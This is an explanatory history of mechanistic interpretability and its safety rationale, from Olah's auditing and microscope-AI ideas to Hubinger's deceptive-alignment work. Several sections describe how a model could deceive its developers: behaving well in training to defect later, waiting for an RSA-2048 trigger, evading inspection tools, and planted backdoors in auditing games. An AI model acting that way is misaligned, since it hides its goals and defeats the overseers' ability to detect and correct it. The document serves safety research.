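# How the safety case for mechanistic interpretability changed, 2018 to 2026

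## What mechanistic interpretability is and how it could make AI safer

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and so are most systems that recognise images. Developers choose a network's layout and training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Because developers do not write the rules that the network follows, researchers in this field try to work them out from the numbers.

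Many interpretability researchers expect their work to make AI safer, but their explanation of how has changed considerably since 2018. Some wanted to audit networks before release, or to catch models that deceive their developers. Others hoped to understand a model completely. Since 2025, support has grown for a more modest case, that examining a model's internals provides one imperfect signal among several.

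*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts people as understanding a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. The paper also separates the field from work that explains single decisions. Such work might explain why a bank's model turned down one applicant, whereas mechanistic researchers want to know how the model handles applications in general.

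### Why a trained network is opaque

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei contrasts AI models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but nobody can say precisely why a language model summarising a financial document chose one word over another. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compares training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions and steer the growth but do not design the resulting structure.

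The opacity is odd, because the developer can see everything. The basic unit of a network is the neuron. In a common design it takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, which then stay fixed. The outputs $a$, called *activations*, change with every input. Researchers can run experiments on a network that neuroscientists can't run on a living brain. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

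Researchers can't tell what an activation of 0.83 in neuron 211 represents from the number alone. Watching the neuron for longer may not help, because one neuron can be active on unrelated kinds of text. In one small language model, the Anthropic researchers found a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### Features, circuits and superposition

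An easier example is InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found a neuron in one of its later layers that responds to cars. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own reasoning, that the network represents internally. The presence of a car is a feature, and so are the presence of a wheel and the presence of a window, which the network detects before the car neuron computes its sum.

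A *circuit* is a group of connected features or components that carry out a computation. In the car circuit, the car neuron responds most when window detectors fire in the upper part of the image patch it covers and wheel detectors fire in the lower part. Researchers can interpret a weight once they know which features it connects. They can also test the explanation. If it is right, a picture with the wheels above the windows should excite the neuron less, and researchers should be able to predict what will change when they set the wheel weights to zero.

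In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, though they had expected another pure car detector. They called this *superposition*, meaning that the network stores more features than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

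So a feature need not be a neuron. The activations of a layer with $n$ neurons form a list of $n$ numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in $n$-dimensional space, and a feature usually corresponds to a direction in that space, that is, to a particular mixture of neurons. If $d_{\text{car}}$ and $d_{\text{dog}}$ are the directions for cars and dogs, and $x_{\text{car}}$ and $x_{\text{dog}}$ measure how strongly each is present, the layer's activations are roughly

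$$h = x_{\text{car}}\,d_{\text{car}} + x_{\text{dog}}\,d_{\text{dog}} + \dots$$

In an $n$-dimensional space, only $n$ directions can be perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that networks use these additional directions to represent more features, which then interfere with one another.

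A toy case with three features (car, dog and teapot) and two neurons shows the drawback. The three features' directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the next layer measures how far the activations point along that feature's direction and turns negative readings into zero. If the picture holds only a car, the readings are 1 for car and −0.5 for the other two, which become zero, so nothing is lost. If it holds a car and a dog, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well only when features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues found the same when they trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were present most of the time, but stored extra ones at overlapping angles when each was usually absent.

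Superposition makes a network's weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

### Tools for finding and testing features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It turns the activations $h$ of one layer into a much longer list $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

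$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ while a penalty pushes the entries of $f$ towards zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and researchers hope that each direction is one feature. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way. A person or another language model then has to look at the inputs on which an entry is active and propose a name for it. In the layer where cars and dogs share neurons, one entry would ideally be active for pictures of cars, whether or not they also contained a dog.

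With a *probe*, the researcher picks the property first. She collects pictures with and without cars, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, to tell the two sets apart. This takes little time or compute, but a probe can only find a property that somebody thought to look for. It also shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. And a probe trained to detect cars may have learned to detect roads instead.

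*Steering* is a way to check whether a network uses a direction. The researcher adds some multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, or removes it, and looks at how the output changes. If adding the car direction while a classifier processes a picture of an empty street makes it answer "car", the network makes some use of that direction. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its language models, and Amodei recounts that the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

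### What a look inside could add

Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering are *white-box* methods, meaning they use a model's internals. *Black-box* methods use only its inputs and outputs. For example, a tester asks the model questions and grades the answers. Black-box testing catches many problems. In 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-4o began to flatter its users extremely. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. Potts (2025) observes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that, as far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's mechanisms played any part.

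A model's behaviour is weaker evidence when the model may be hiding something. Amodei compares talking to a model to test it for deceit with asking a man whether he is a terrorist. How he answers may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. The extreme version of this worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model with goals its developers did not intend behaves well in training because it expects this to serve those goals.

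Knowing a model's features does not necessarily lower any risk. An argument that it would needs a *theory of impact*, a stated chain of steps from a line of research to lower risk from AI. For example, researchers could learn to recognise the circuits that produce deceit, and a developer could check a new model for them before release, find a problem that black-box tests had missed, and hold the model back. Any step can fail even if the others succeed; a perfect detector achieves little if the developer releases the model anyway. Amodei himself acknowledges the gap between understanding a model and making it safer, asking "So what?" after supposing that researchers knew every concept and circuit in it.

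How mechanistic interpretability could make AI safer depends on its intended use, and some uses require understanding much more of a model than others.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. Suppose an inspector traces the circuit behind the answer "fish" and finds a strong positive weight from a finger detector. She can test the classifier on a photo of an empty hand. If it answers "fish", she has confirmed the flaw without having to examine unrelated parts of the network, such as the neurons that detect cars.

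Crude tools can be good enough for this. A probe that cannot distinguish a model recognising deception from a model practising it will flag both, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that it is still useful because it helps investigators catch the deceptive behaviour. A suspected flaw still needs to be confirmed, either by intervening on the model's internals or by finding an input that triggers it. Without that check, researchers can be misled, because they can often come up with a plausible story about the inputs that most activate a direction, even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily.

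Now suppose the inspector has to certify that the classifier never relies on fingers, for any category. This is harder than exposing a flaw, which only required finding one mechanism, because she has to show that no mechanism in the model relies on fingers. Finding none among the circuits she has examined is weak evidence until she knows what she has missed.

A sparse autoencoder can miss a large share of what a model knows. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) confirmed that the language model Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them in a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features. They could measure this gap because the boroughs are all known, but nobody has a complete list of the harmful mechanisms in a language model. If a dangerous feature were as easy to miss as a borough, a search like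 this would fail to find it about four times in ten.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a model's general pretraining text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat-formatted text had one.

Even a complete list of features would not be enough to show that a model is safe. Elhage and colleagues expect any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, so researchers should not hope to find that a model has no deception feature. A better claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, such as those that shape what the model tells its users, and showing this requires a map of circuits as well. The claim must also hold for every input the model might receive, including inputs unlike any in testing, and an explanation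 of a single answer cannot show that. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) distinguish graphs that describe why a model behaved as it did on a specific example from a global analysis that would support reasoning about the model more broadly. They consider the interference that superposition causes among weights a central obstacle to moving from such graphs to a global analysis.

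Enumerative safety is the most direct attempt at a claim about everything in a model. The idea is to list all of the model's features and check that none is dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues suggest a narrower, less demanding version. If researchers could identify every component, rough descriptions might be enough to establish that none concerned bioweapons, and hence that the model probably could not teach anyone to make one. Researchers would not need to understand each component as well, but they would still have to find them all.

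### Monitoring, training and general science

A developer can also monitor a model in use by running a probe on the activations behind each answer, much as online platforms run content filters. The probe's usefulness depends on how many bad cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. The developer doesn't need to understand the rest of the network, and the probe can rely on a correlation as long as it holds for the requests the model actually receives. For example, a car probe that actually detects roads works well when the cars are on roads, but fails when a car is parked in a field.

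Such a monitor covers only the property its makers chose. Sharkey and colleagues describe an alternative, mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an action when the model produces it through an unusual internal mechanism, even if nobody can interpret that mechanism. This would require a reliable way to tell mechanisms apart, but very little description of them.

Guiding training demands more of interpretability, because developers change the model based on what they find. Amodei hopes developers will eventually use interpretability as doctors use MRI, scanning the model, treating the problem, and scanning again to check the treatment. Interpretability might also help developers choose training data or edit a mechanism directly. Superposition makes editing risky, because weakening the neurons that carry the car feature in the dog layer will also damage the recognition of dogs. The editor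 therefore has to understand both the target and whatever shares its parts. Sharkey and colleagues think changing a piece of knowledge is harder than deleting it, and they acknowledge that knowledge may be stored in large, overlapping mechanisms that nobody can cleanly separate.

Interpretability can contribute to general science without fully explaining a network. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues unexpectedly found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons seem to help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Sharkey and colleagues report that other researchers have extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Using results like these to make AI safer would take much more work, mostly to build better probes, edits and audits. Potts still defends the investment. He compares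 saying that AI can do without scientific theories to saying that structural engineers can do without models of wind shear.

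## 2018 to 2020: inspecting networks before deployment

In March 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues ended *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article about visualising an image classifier, by saying they hoped such tools would help people oversee AI systems and build safe ones, but they argued for this only briefly. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published a full rationale on 1 November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. At the time, Olah led the Clarity team, which worked on interpretability at OpenAI.

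Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, but he warned that everything in it was his own interpretation. In a comment under the post, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" of his views. He added that many of the ideas came from a wider group around *Distill*, the online journal he had founded, and that not everyone in the group would agree with him about safety.

The post lists four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance: auditing, deliberate design, feedback on a model's process, and what he called microscope AI.

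### Auditing and the mulligan

Before releasing a network, a developer would use every available interpretability tool to see what it had learned. The network might have learned a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the intended goal that happened to work in training. The classifier that identifies fish by the anglers' fingers learned a harmless one. If the proxy was dangerous, the developer would discard the network and train another, which Hubinger calls a mulligan, after the free second shot in golf. Ideally, developers would audit throughout the process of building more capable systems, not only right before release.

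Hubinger stated a limit to the argument from the start. He says the mulligan could help a good deal as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools, and he names deceptive alignment as a case where it might do so.

Suppose that of 100 trained models, 60 are sound, 30 have ordinary flaws and 10 can hide their flaws from the tools. An audit that catches half of the ordinary flaws and none of the hidden ones rejects 15 models. Among the 85 that pass, the share with any flaw falls from 40% to 29%, but the share that can hide their flaws rises from 10% to 12%. Repeating the audit would still catch none of those 10 models.

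The Clarity team wanted audits that would reliably catch problems, and it measured progress with an *auditing game*. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher, given only the altered network, must use interpretability tools to work out exactly what changed, without looking at the network's mistakes.

Ordinary tests could easily miss this alteration because the network still correctly labels photos of dogs alone and cats alone. An auditor might instead trace the strongest positive weights back from the rifle output, expecting to find detectors for barrels and triggers. A neuron that fires only when the dog and cat detectors are both active would reveal the alteration.

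Olah hoped that success against a human opponent would carry over to real alignment problems. But the game is easier than a real audit because the auditor knows there is something to find and the network itself does nothing to hide it. Hubinger's post gives no results, and Daniel Filan, who reviewed it about a year later, asked how the auditors had done. Researchers returned to the idea with language models starting in 2024.

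How much an auditor must understand about a network depends on what the audit is meant to catch. *Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay on the Clarity team's work, describes a demanding case in which an auditor reads all of a network's knowledge off its weights, discovers that an AI meant to run a paperclip factory has been learning about biological weapons, and shuts it down before it becomes competent. This would require what the essay calls exact transparency, which it says is nowhere near achievable in practice.

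Olah was willing to settle for much less. In 2021, by then at Anthropic, he ranked the possible outcomes in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. At best, researchers would understand a powerful system completely. Failing that, they might understand one aspect of it, such as whether it was manipulating someone at that moment. If even that proved too hard, they could still catch problems with some probability, and learn from those how common such problems were. He called this last case a mulligan. The early rationale therefore already included imperfect audits as a fallback.

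### Deliberate design and the worry about speed

Olah's second route would change how developers build networks. In 2019 they mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored best on benchmarks. With better tools they could work out why a model succeeds, improve it on purpose, and learn where it is likely to fail.

Olah also expected a less direct benefit. If developers got used to understanding part of a model, they might start to worry about the rest. Similarly, someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge. Once he has seen a proper structural analysis, he will notice when a bridge lacks one.

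But tools that help developers build better models may also bring dangerous models sooner. Olah agreed that this was a real drawback but bet that the benefits would outweigh it. As Hubinger reports his argument, the effect depends on whether people can design better networks than automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network layouts. If they can, interpretability speeds up progress but also moves the field towards models that people understand, which should help considerably with alignment. If they can't, interpretability doesn't speed up progress in this way, and developers can still use it to audit models.

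A commenter called Raemon raised a third possibility, that developers might learn enough to build general intelligence but not enough to make it reliable. Hubinger answered that opaque methods could probably produce general intelligence, since evolution had done so by blind search, and that transparency would open up additional, safer paths to it. His answer makes Raemon's case less likely but doesn't rule it out, and he accepted that the new paths might also be shorter.

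Olah's experience suggested that the danger of interpretability speeding up AI progress was not close. His team had found a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature, and guessed that adding neurons there might help the model detect it better. Meanwhile, he told the commenters, someone else had added many layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. He expected interpretability to improve safety well before it could compete with that approach, and said he would be more cautious if it were already speeding up progress.

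Olah asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once interpretability offered this, but it would then also start to add to capabilities.

### Feedback on the process

The third route brings interpretability into training. Usually a person or an automatic score rates a model's output, and training adjusts the weights to improve the rating. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had suggested in 2018 that people could also rate how the model reached its decision. One simple version would minimise

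$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{process}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises reasoning that looks wrong through the tools, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. The 2018 article notes that nearly all of its techniques are differentiable, so a training procedure can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter what the tools display.

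Inspecting a network could help when bad reasoning rarely produces a visibly bad answer. For example, a bias may affect each of a model's decisions so slightly that a person rating them one at a time finds nothing wrong. In Hubinger's account, Olah compared the method to asking students to show their work.

The 2018 article also contains the main objection, that training might produce a model that only looks right in the interface. Suppose a developer penalises the fish classifier whenever its finger detector contributes to the answer "fish". The classifier may stop relying on fingers, or it may come to represent them with a mixture of neurons that the tools don't show. In the second case, the developer has also weakened the first route, because the network has already been through training that rewards passing the inspection.

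Hubinger acknowledged the risk but thought the method could steer training away from bad, uninterpretable models. He also thought an overseer could use *model diffing*, the Clarity team's attempt to compare two models concept by concept, to follow how a single model changes during training.

### Microscope AI

In the fourth route, developers would train a model to predict data, study what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. The model would never act in the world. Nick Cammarata, a member of the Clarity team, coined the term *microscope AI* for such a system.

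Hubinger illustrates the idea with Google Translate. People normally use the translations it produces. A microscope would instead give them access to the linguistic knowledge inside it, perhaps including regularities that no linguist has described. Olah thought this was safer than building agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting, because he believed that agents trained by trial and error could cause a much wider range of accidents.

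Two commenters raised the concern that training the microscope could itself be unsafe. Ofer concluded that developers should use only safe training procedures for it and not train arbitrarily capable models. Steven Byrnes considered it an open question whether any safe procedure for training such a model exists.

Competition was the bigger problem. Olah accepted that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, so he put most of his hopes on the other three routes. He thought microscopes might still be viable if the machine learning field changed its priorities, or if the leading group of developers was far enough ahead of its rivals to accept a temporary disadvantage.

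Filan's review proposed the game of Go as a test. Strong Go programs had already changed how people played, but players had learned from the programs' outputs, which were their moves and estimated chances of winning. Filan knew of no one who had learned anything new about Go from the programs' internals. As far as he knew, nobody even knew whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out satisfactorily. He couldn't tell whether this was for lack of trying.

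### Could anyone understand a whole network?

All four routes depend on people being able to understand large networks. Olah told Hubinger that his confidence that this was possible was one of his biggest differences from other people in AI safety. He compared the task to reverse compilation, which turns machine instructions back into code that programmers can read. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be understandable and faithful to the network.

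Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what "faithful" meant. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team offered a working definition, under which the readable version should be able to replace the original without affecting final accuracy. Researchers could round weights, or delete those that made no difference to accuracy.

That standard is strict for ordinary behaviour but loose for auditing. If one test image in a thousand contains both a dog and a cat, a readable version without the rifle rule will differ from the original in accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, but an auditor who reads it will not find the planted flaw.

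Olah also conjectured how interpretability would change as models improved, which Hubinger's post presents as a curve of interpretability against capability. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Interpretability then falls because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to express the necessary concepts and use confused ones instead. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisper and interpretability rises again. Beyond human level, it falls again because the concepts, though still crisp, become increasingly alien.

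If the curve is right, interpretability should become easier just when AI starts to matter most, then harder again not far past AGI. Hubinger thought this final drop in interpretability might not happen if AI systems helped the human overseer.

The evidence was thin, since the post cites only one pair of models. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. When someone asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate because he hadn't studied it.

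Filan objected that a network can use simple concepts without making them easy to find. People have concepts that other people understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of the brain. InceptionV1's car feature is a good example, because "car" is a clear concept but the network spreads it over its dog neurons. Olah replied to such doubts mainly by pointing to the record so far. He recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and said that those who now expected the approach to fail on language or planning risked moving the goalposts.

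### What *Zoom In* claimed

The Clarity team published its first general statement of the evidence in *Zoom In*, on 10 March 2020. The article argues for a new kind of science more than for a way to make AI safe, but Olah's safety case needed this science to work. Olah and colleagues made three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, they correspond to directions, and researchers can study them rigorously.
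2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

The article calls all three claims "deliberately speculative". It compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. The article says a strong version of an idea can be worth stating even if it might be false.

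The researchers had the most evidence for their claims about particular features. They gave seven kinds of evidence for a family of neurons that seemed to detect curves. Images generated to excite the neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. The weights connected each neuron to simpler curve detectors along the line of the curve, while detectors for the opposite orientation inhibited it. The researchers also set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their own explanation, and it behaved much like the original.

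This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story about a few pictures. Olah had told WIRED, for *Shark or Baseball?*, that people in interpretability often worry about fooling themselves. Building a circuit by hand is a good safeguard, since a wrong explanation should produce a circuit that doesn't work. But the article concedes that the evidence doesn't rule out a rare, different stimulus that also makes the curve detectors fire. This gap is serious for an auditor, even if it may be minor for a scientist, because the rifle rule uses exactly this kind of rare trigger.

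The evidence for the second claim was a handful of circuits. One of them detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them. The article offered only what it called anecdotal evidence for the third claim: a couple of simple features, including curves, had appeared in several image networks. Auditing would take much less work if the third claim were true, because researchers could catalogue features once and look for them in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope, in the article's words, that those models "stop changing every year".

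Size was the most obvious difficulty. Filan doubted that inspecting neurons and weights by hand would scale. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models then had hundreds of billions, more than a million times as many. Olah hoped to close this gap partly by finding patterns that recur across circuits and partly by studying larger structures built out of them. He also thought society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough.

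### Deliberate design and microscopes since 2020

Deliberate design returned in February 2026 as a research programme at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*, Goodfire's Thomas McGrath proposed splitting a model into meaningful parts, predicting what each piece of training data would teach it, and intervening to change what it learns. This combines Olah's second route with much of his third. Goodfire announced the programme alongside a $150 million funding round, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

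The day after McGrath's essay appeared, Benson (2026) raised the old objection again in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asking whether any current version of such training prevents a model from developing harmful behaviour that the tools can't detect. Goodfire itself warns that a crude approach fails because, when developers block the direction for a concept that the data requires, the model eventually learns another way to express it.

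People still hope to use microscope AI, but mainly for science. The journal version of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in September 2025, still lists it as unsolved. The chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters come closer to it than anything Filan could find in Go. In biology, AMIR Lab hopes in *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* to turn models into digital laboratories for early experiments, but notes that researchers can interpret features only as far as existing biological knowledge allows. This is a problem because the features most worth finding are those biologists have not yet named.

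## 2019 to 2022: deceptive alignment as the main reason to look inside

When Evan Hubinger described Olah's mulligan in November 2019, he made an exception for models that actively try to deceive the tools. A few months earlier, he had co-written a paper about such models, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It argued that training could produce a model that behaves well only because good behaviour protects a different goal. These models became Hubinger's main reason to study a model's internals, because ordinary testing would probably miss the deception.

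### How a model could come to deceive its developers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that score well on the developer's objective. It might find weights that make the network an optimizer too, with an objective of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

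The two objectives can differ. Suppose developers train an agent to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to reach something red would navigate competently to the furniture.

This is still an ordinary proxy, and a test with blue doors would expose it. Hubinger and colleagues propose that deceptive alignment also requires three conditions:

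1. The model's objective extends past the next update to its weights, so that what later versions of the model do matters to it.
2. The model can tell that training selects for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end, either because training will finish or because of something the model does.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the conditions for deceptive alignment with an agent on a small grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The agent knows there are two training episodes and three afterwards. If it goes to B during training, the developers' procedure changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and then switches, it reaches B three times. With $D$ episodes after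 training, the agent reaches B more often by waiting whenever $D > 1$.

An agent that cares only about the current episode would go straight to B, and so would one that didn't know about the modification. An agent that expected training to last forever would gain nothing by waiting.

The paper treated whether these conditions are possible separately from whether they are likely, and it described its analysis as speculative. It gave reasons both for and against expecting deception. A deceptive model has to spend some computation looking for chances to defect, so pressure to compute quickly should make deception less likely. But the model can work out what the developers want from its surroundings instead of storing a full description, so pressure towards simplicity might make deception more likely. Once a model behaves well for strategic reasons, its real objective has little effect on its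 outputs, so training has little to correct.

### What a passed test is worth

A passed test is evidence of soundness only if a deceptive model would be less likely to pass it:

$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{sound})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}$$

If both kinds of model always pass, the last fraction is 1, and passing is no evidence of which kind a model is, however many tests the developer runs. Testing still works against deceptive models that sometimes slip up. A model that failed one test in a hundred would pass all of 300 independent tests only about 5% of the time.

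Hubinger and colleagues doubted that developers could make tests indistinguishable from real use, because people want AI systems to solve new problems, and new problems look different from training. A model might also detect that it had been running longer than usual or had accumulated more memories.

One of their examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. A model could behave well until it saw the factors, which it could check with a single multiplication. The developers can't recreate this situation in a test because they can't compute the factors either.

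Failing to detect a deceptive model might also be hard to correct later. Hubinger said on the podcast The Inside View that he expected later AI systems to be near copies of the first really powerful one, with about the same degree of alignment, because training would cost too much for developers to risk a different method. If he is right, one undetected failure would be repeated in many systems.

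### Why internals seemed harder to fake

Under the 2019 definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. Two agents may both go to corner A in every test, one because A is its objective and the other because it is waiting for a chance to go to B. Since they would behave differently later, they must differ internally. Someone who could read the whole computation could therefore tell them apart without guessing which situation would make the second agent go to B.

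A model can also control its outputs more easily than its weights, because training sets the weights. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues consider a possible exception, in which a model arranges to perform worse whenever its objective changes, so that training does not change the objective.

It follows from the argument that the two agents differ internally, but not that people could find and recognise the difference in a model that may be hiding it. The second point is an assumption, and Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to have shown it. They wrote that selecting models by their internal workings was out of reach, mainly because transparency methods were too limited. They also warned that it might require the overseer to be better at searching for problems than the model was at hiding them.

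### Proof and ordinary engineering

People working on AI safety were already arguing about this assumption in 2019. In one online discussion, a participant complained of a wave of unexamined optimism about transparency tools. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the tools were unlikely to satisfy anyone who wanted proof that an advanced system was safe, or who expected AI capabilities to jump suddenly.

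If AI improved gradually, though, Shah expected regular engineering practices to work well, and he considered transparency tools the most obvious one to try. Engineers achieve high reliability without proof, which is enough if the first failure isn't fatal. The critic replied that competition might lead people to deploy faulty systems anyway. Shah answered that this was more a problem of social coordination, and that engineering would at least let people notice the fault. The critic accepted that the tools might help people notice faults, but said the complaint had been about people who expected the tools to solve alignment.

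Another participant defended imperfect tools by comparing them to the approximate physics that engineers use. An explanation of a network might be wrong in some percentage of cases, but a bridge doesn't seek out the cases where the engineer's equations fail. This defence works against ordinary proxies but not against a deceptive model, which has a reason to keep its bad behaviour where the explanation is wrong. The participant later agreed that naive use of the tools can fail there. Shah's argument has the same weakness, since it depends on learning from early failures, which a deceptive model would avoid.

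### Eleven proposals that needed better tools

Hubinger (2020) compared ways to build advanced AI using the machine learning methods of the time in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. For each one, he asked whether people would want a model to pursue the training objective, whether training would produce a model that pursued it, and whether the method could compete on cost and usefulness. His answers to the second question relied heavily on transparency tools.

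The first proposal mainly gives developers a chance to find problems and try again before release. They train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, then inspect it for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. Hubinger found it plausible that inspection would catch an agent pursuing a proxy for the intended goal, but unlikely that it would catch a deceptive one. He thought developers would probably have to make the checks part of training to prevent deception from arising.

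Two versions of *imitative amplification* show the difference. In this method, a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. In one version, the person periodically inspects the model with help from an earlier copy of it. If the model becomes deceptive between inspections, it may be able to hide this by the next one. In the other version, training continually penalises whatever the inspector finds, so deception may never begin. However, the model may just learn to pass the inspection, a drawback raised in 2018.

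Hubinger therefore suggested that inspectors try to verify a simpler property, *myopia*, so that they wouldn't have to recognise deception itself. A myopic model picks each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what a person would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. It wouldn't sacrifice anything now to protect an objective later, so it would fail the first of the 2019 conditions.

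Other proposals used the tools differently. In *STEM AI*, developers train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and use the tools to make sure it isn't thinking about anything else. In a version of *debate*, two models argue before a human judge, and each can win by finding evidence of deception in the other's internals. Hubinger pointed out that the debaters would need examples of caught deception to learn from, and that producing them would seem to require building deceptive models.

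He repeatedly concluded that whether a proposal was likely to work depended on which transparency tools the overseer had. The overview shows that safety researchers were asking a lot of interpretability, but it contains no evidence that interpretability could do what they needed.

### Auditing as practice for harder problems

In August 2021 Hubinger published *Automating Auditing*, a research proposal written for Redwood Research, then a new alignment organisation. He thought something like it would be a critical step for the transparency part of each of the 11 proposals.

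The plan moves the Clarity team's auditing game from image classifiers to language models. A judge specifies how a model should behave, and an attacker modifies a model so that it breaks the specification. The auditor then has to describe in words what is wrong. The auditor can examine the modified model's internals, but not its training data or the original model.

Unlike the Clarity team's auditor, this one may also run the model on any input. Hubinger allowed this because he wanted interpretability tools to be judged against ordinary testing. In one of his examples, the attacker trains the model on media from one side of politics. An auditor who notices only that the model produces too much political text gets a medium-low score. In another, the attacker trains the model on false facts about capital cities, and an auditor who discovers this by reading the facts stored in the model gets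 a high score.

Researchers would then train a language model to do the auditor's job. They would modify many models, pair each with a description of the change, and teach the language model to produce the description. It might receive a modified model's weights as special symbols, much as some models take in images. Hubinger thought the techniques of 2021 could fully automate auditing.

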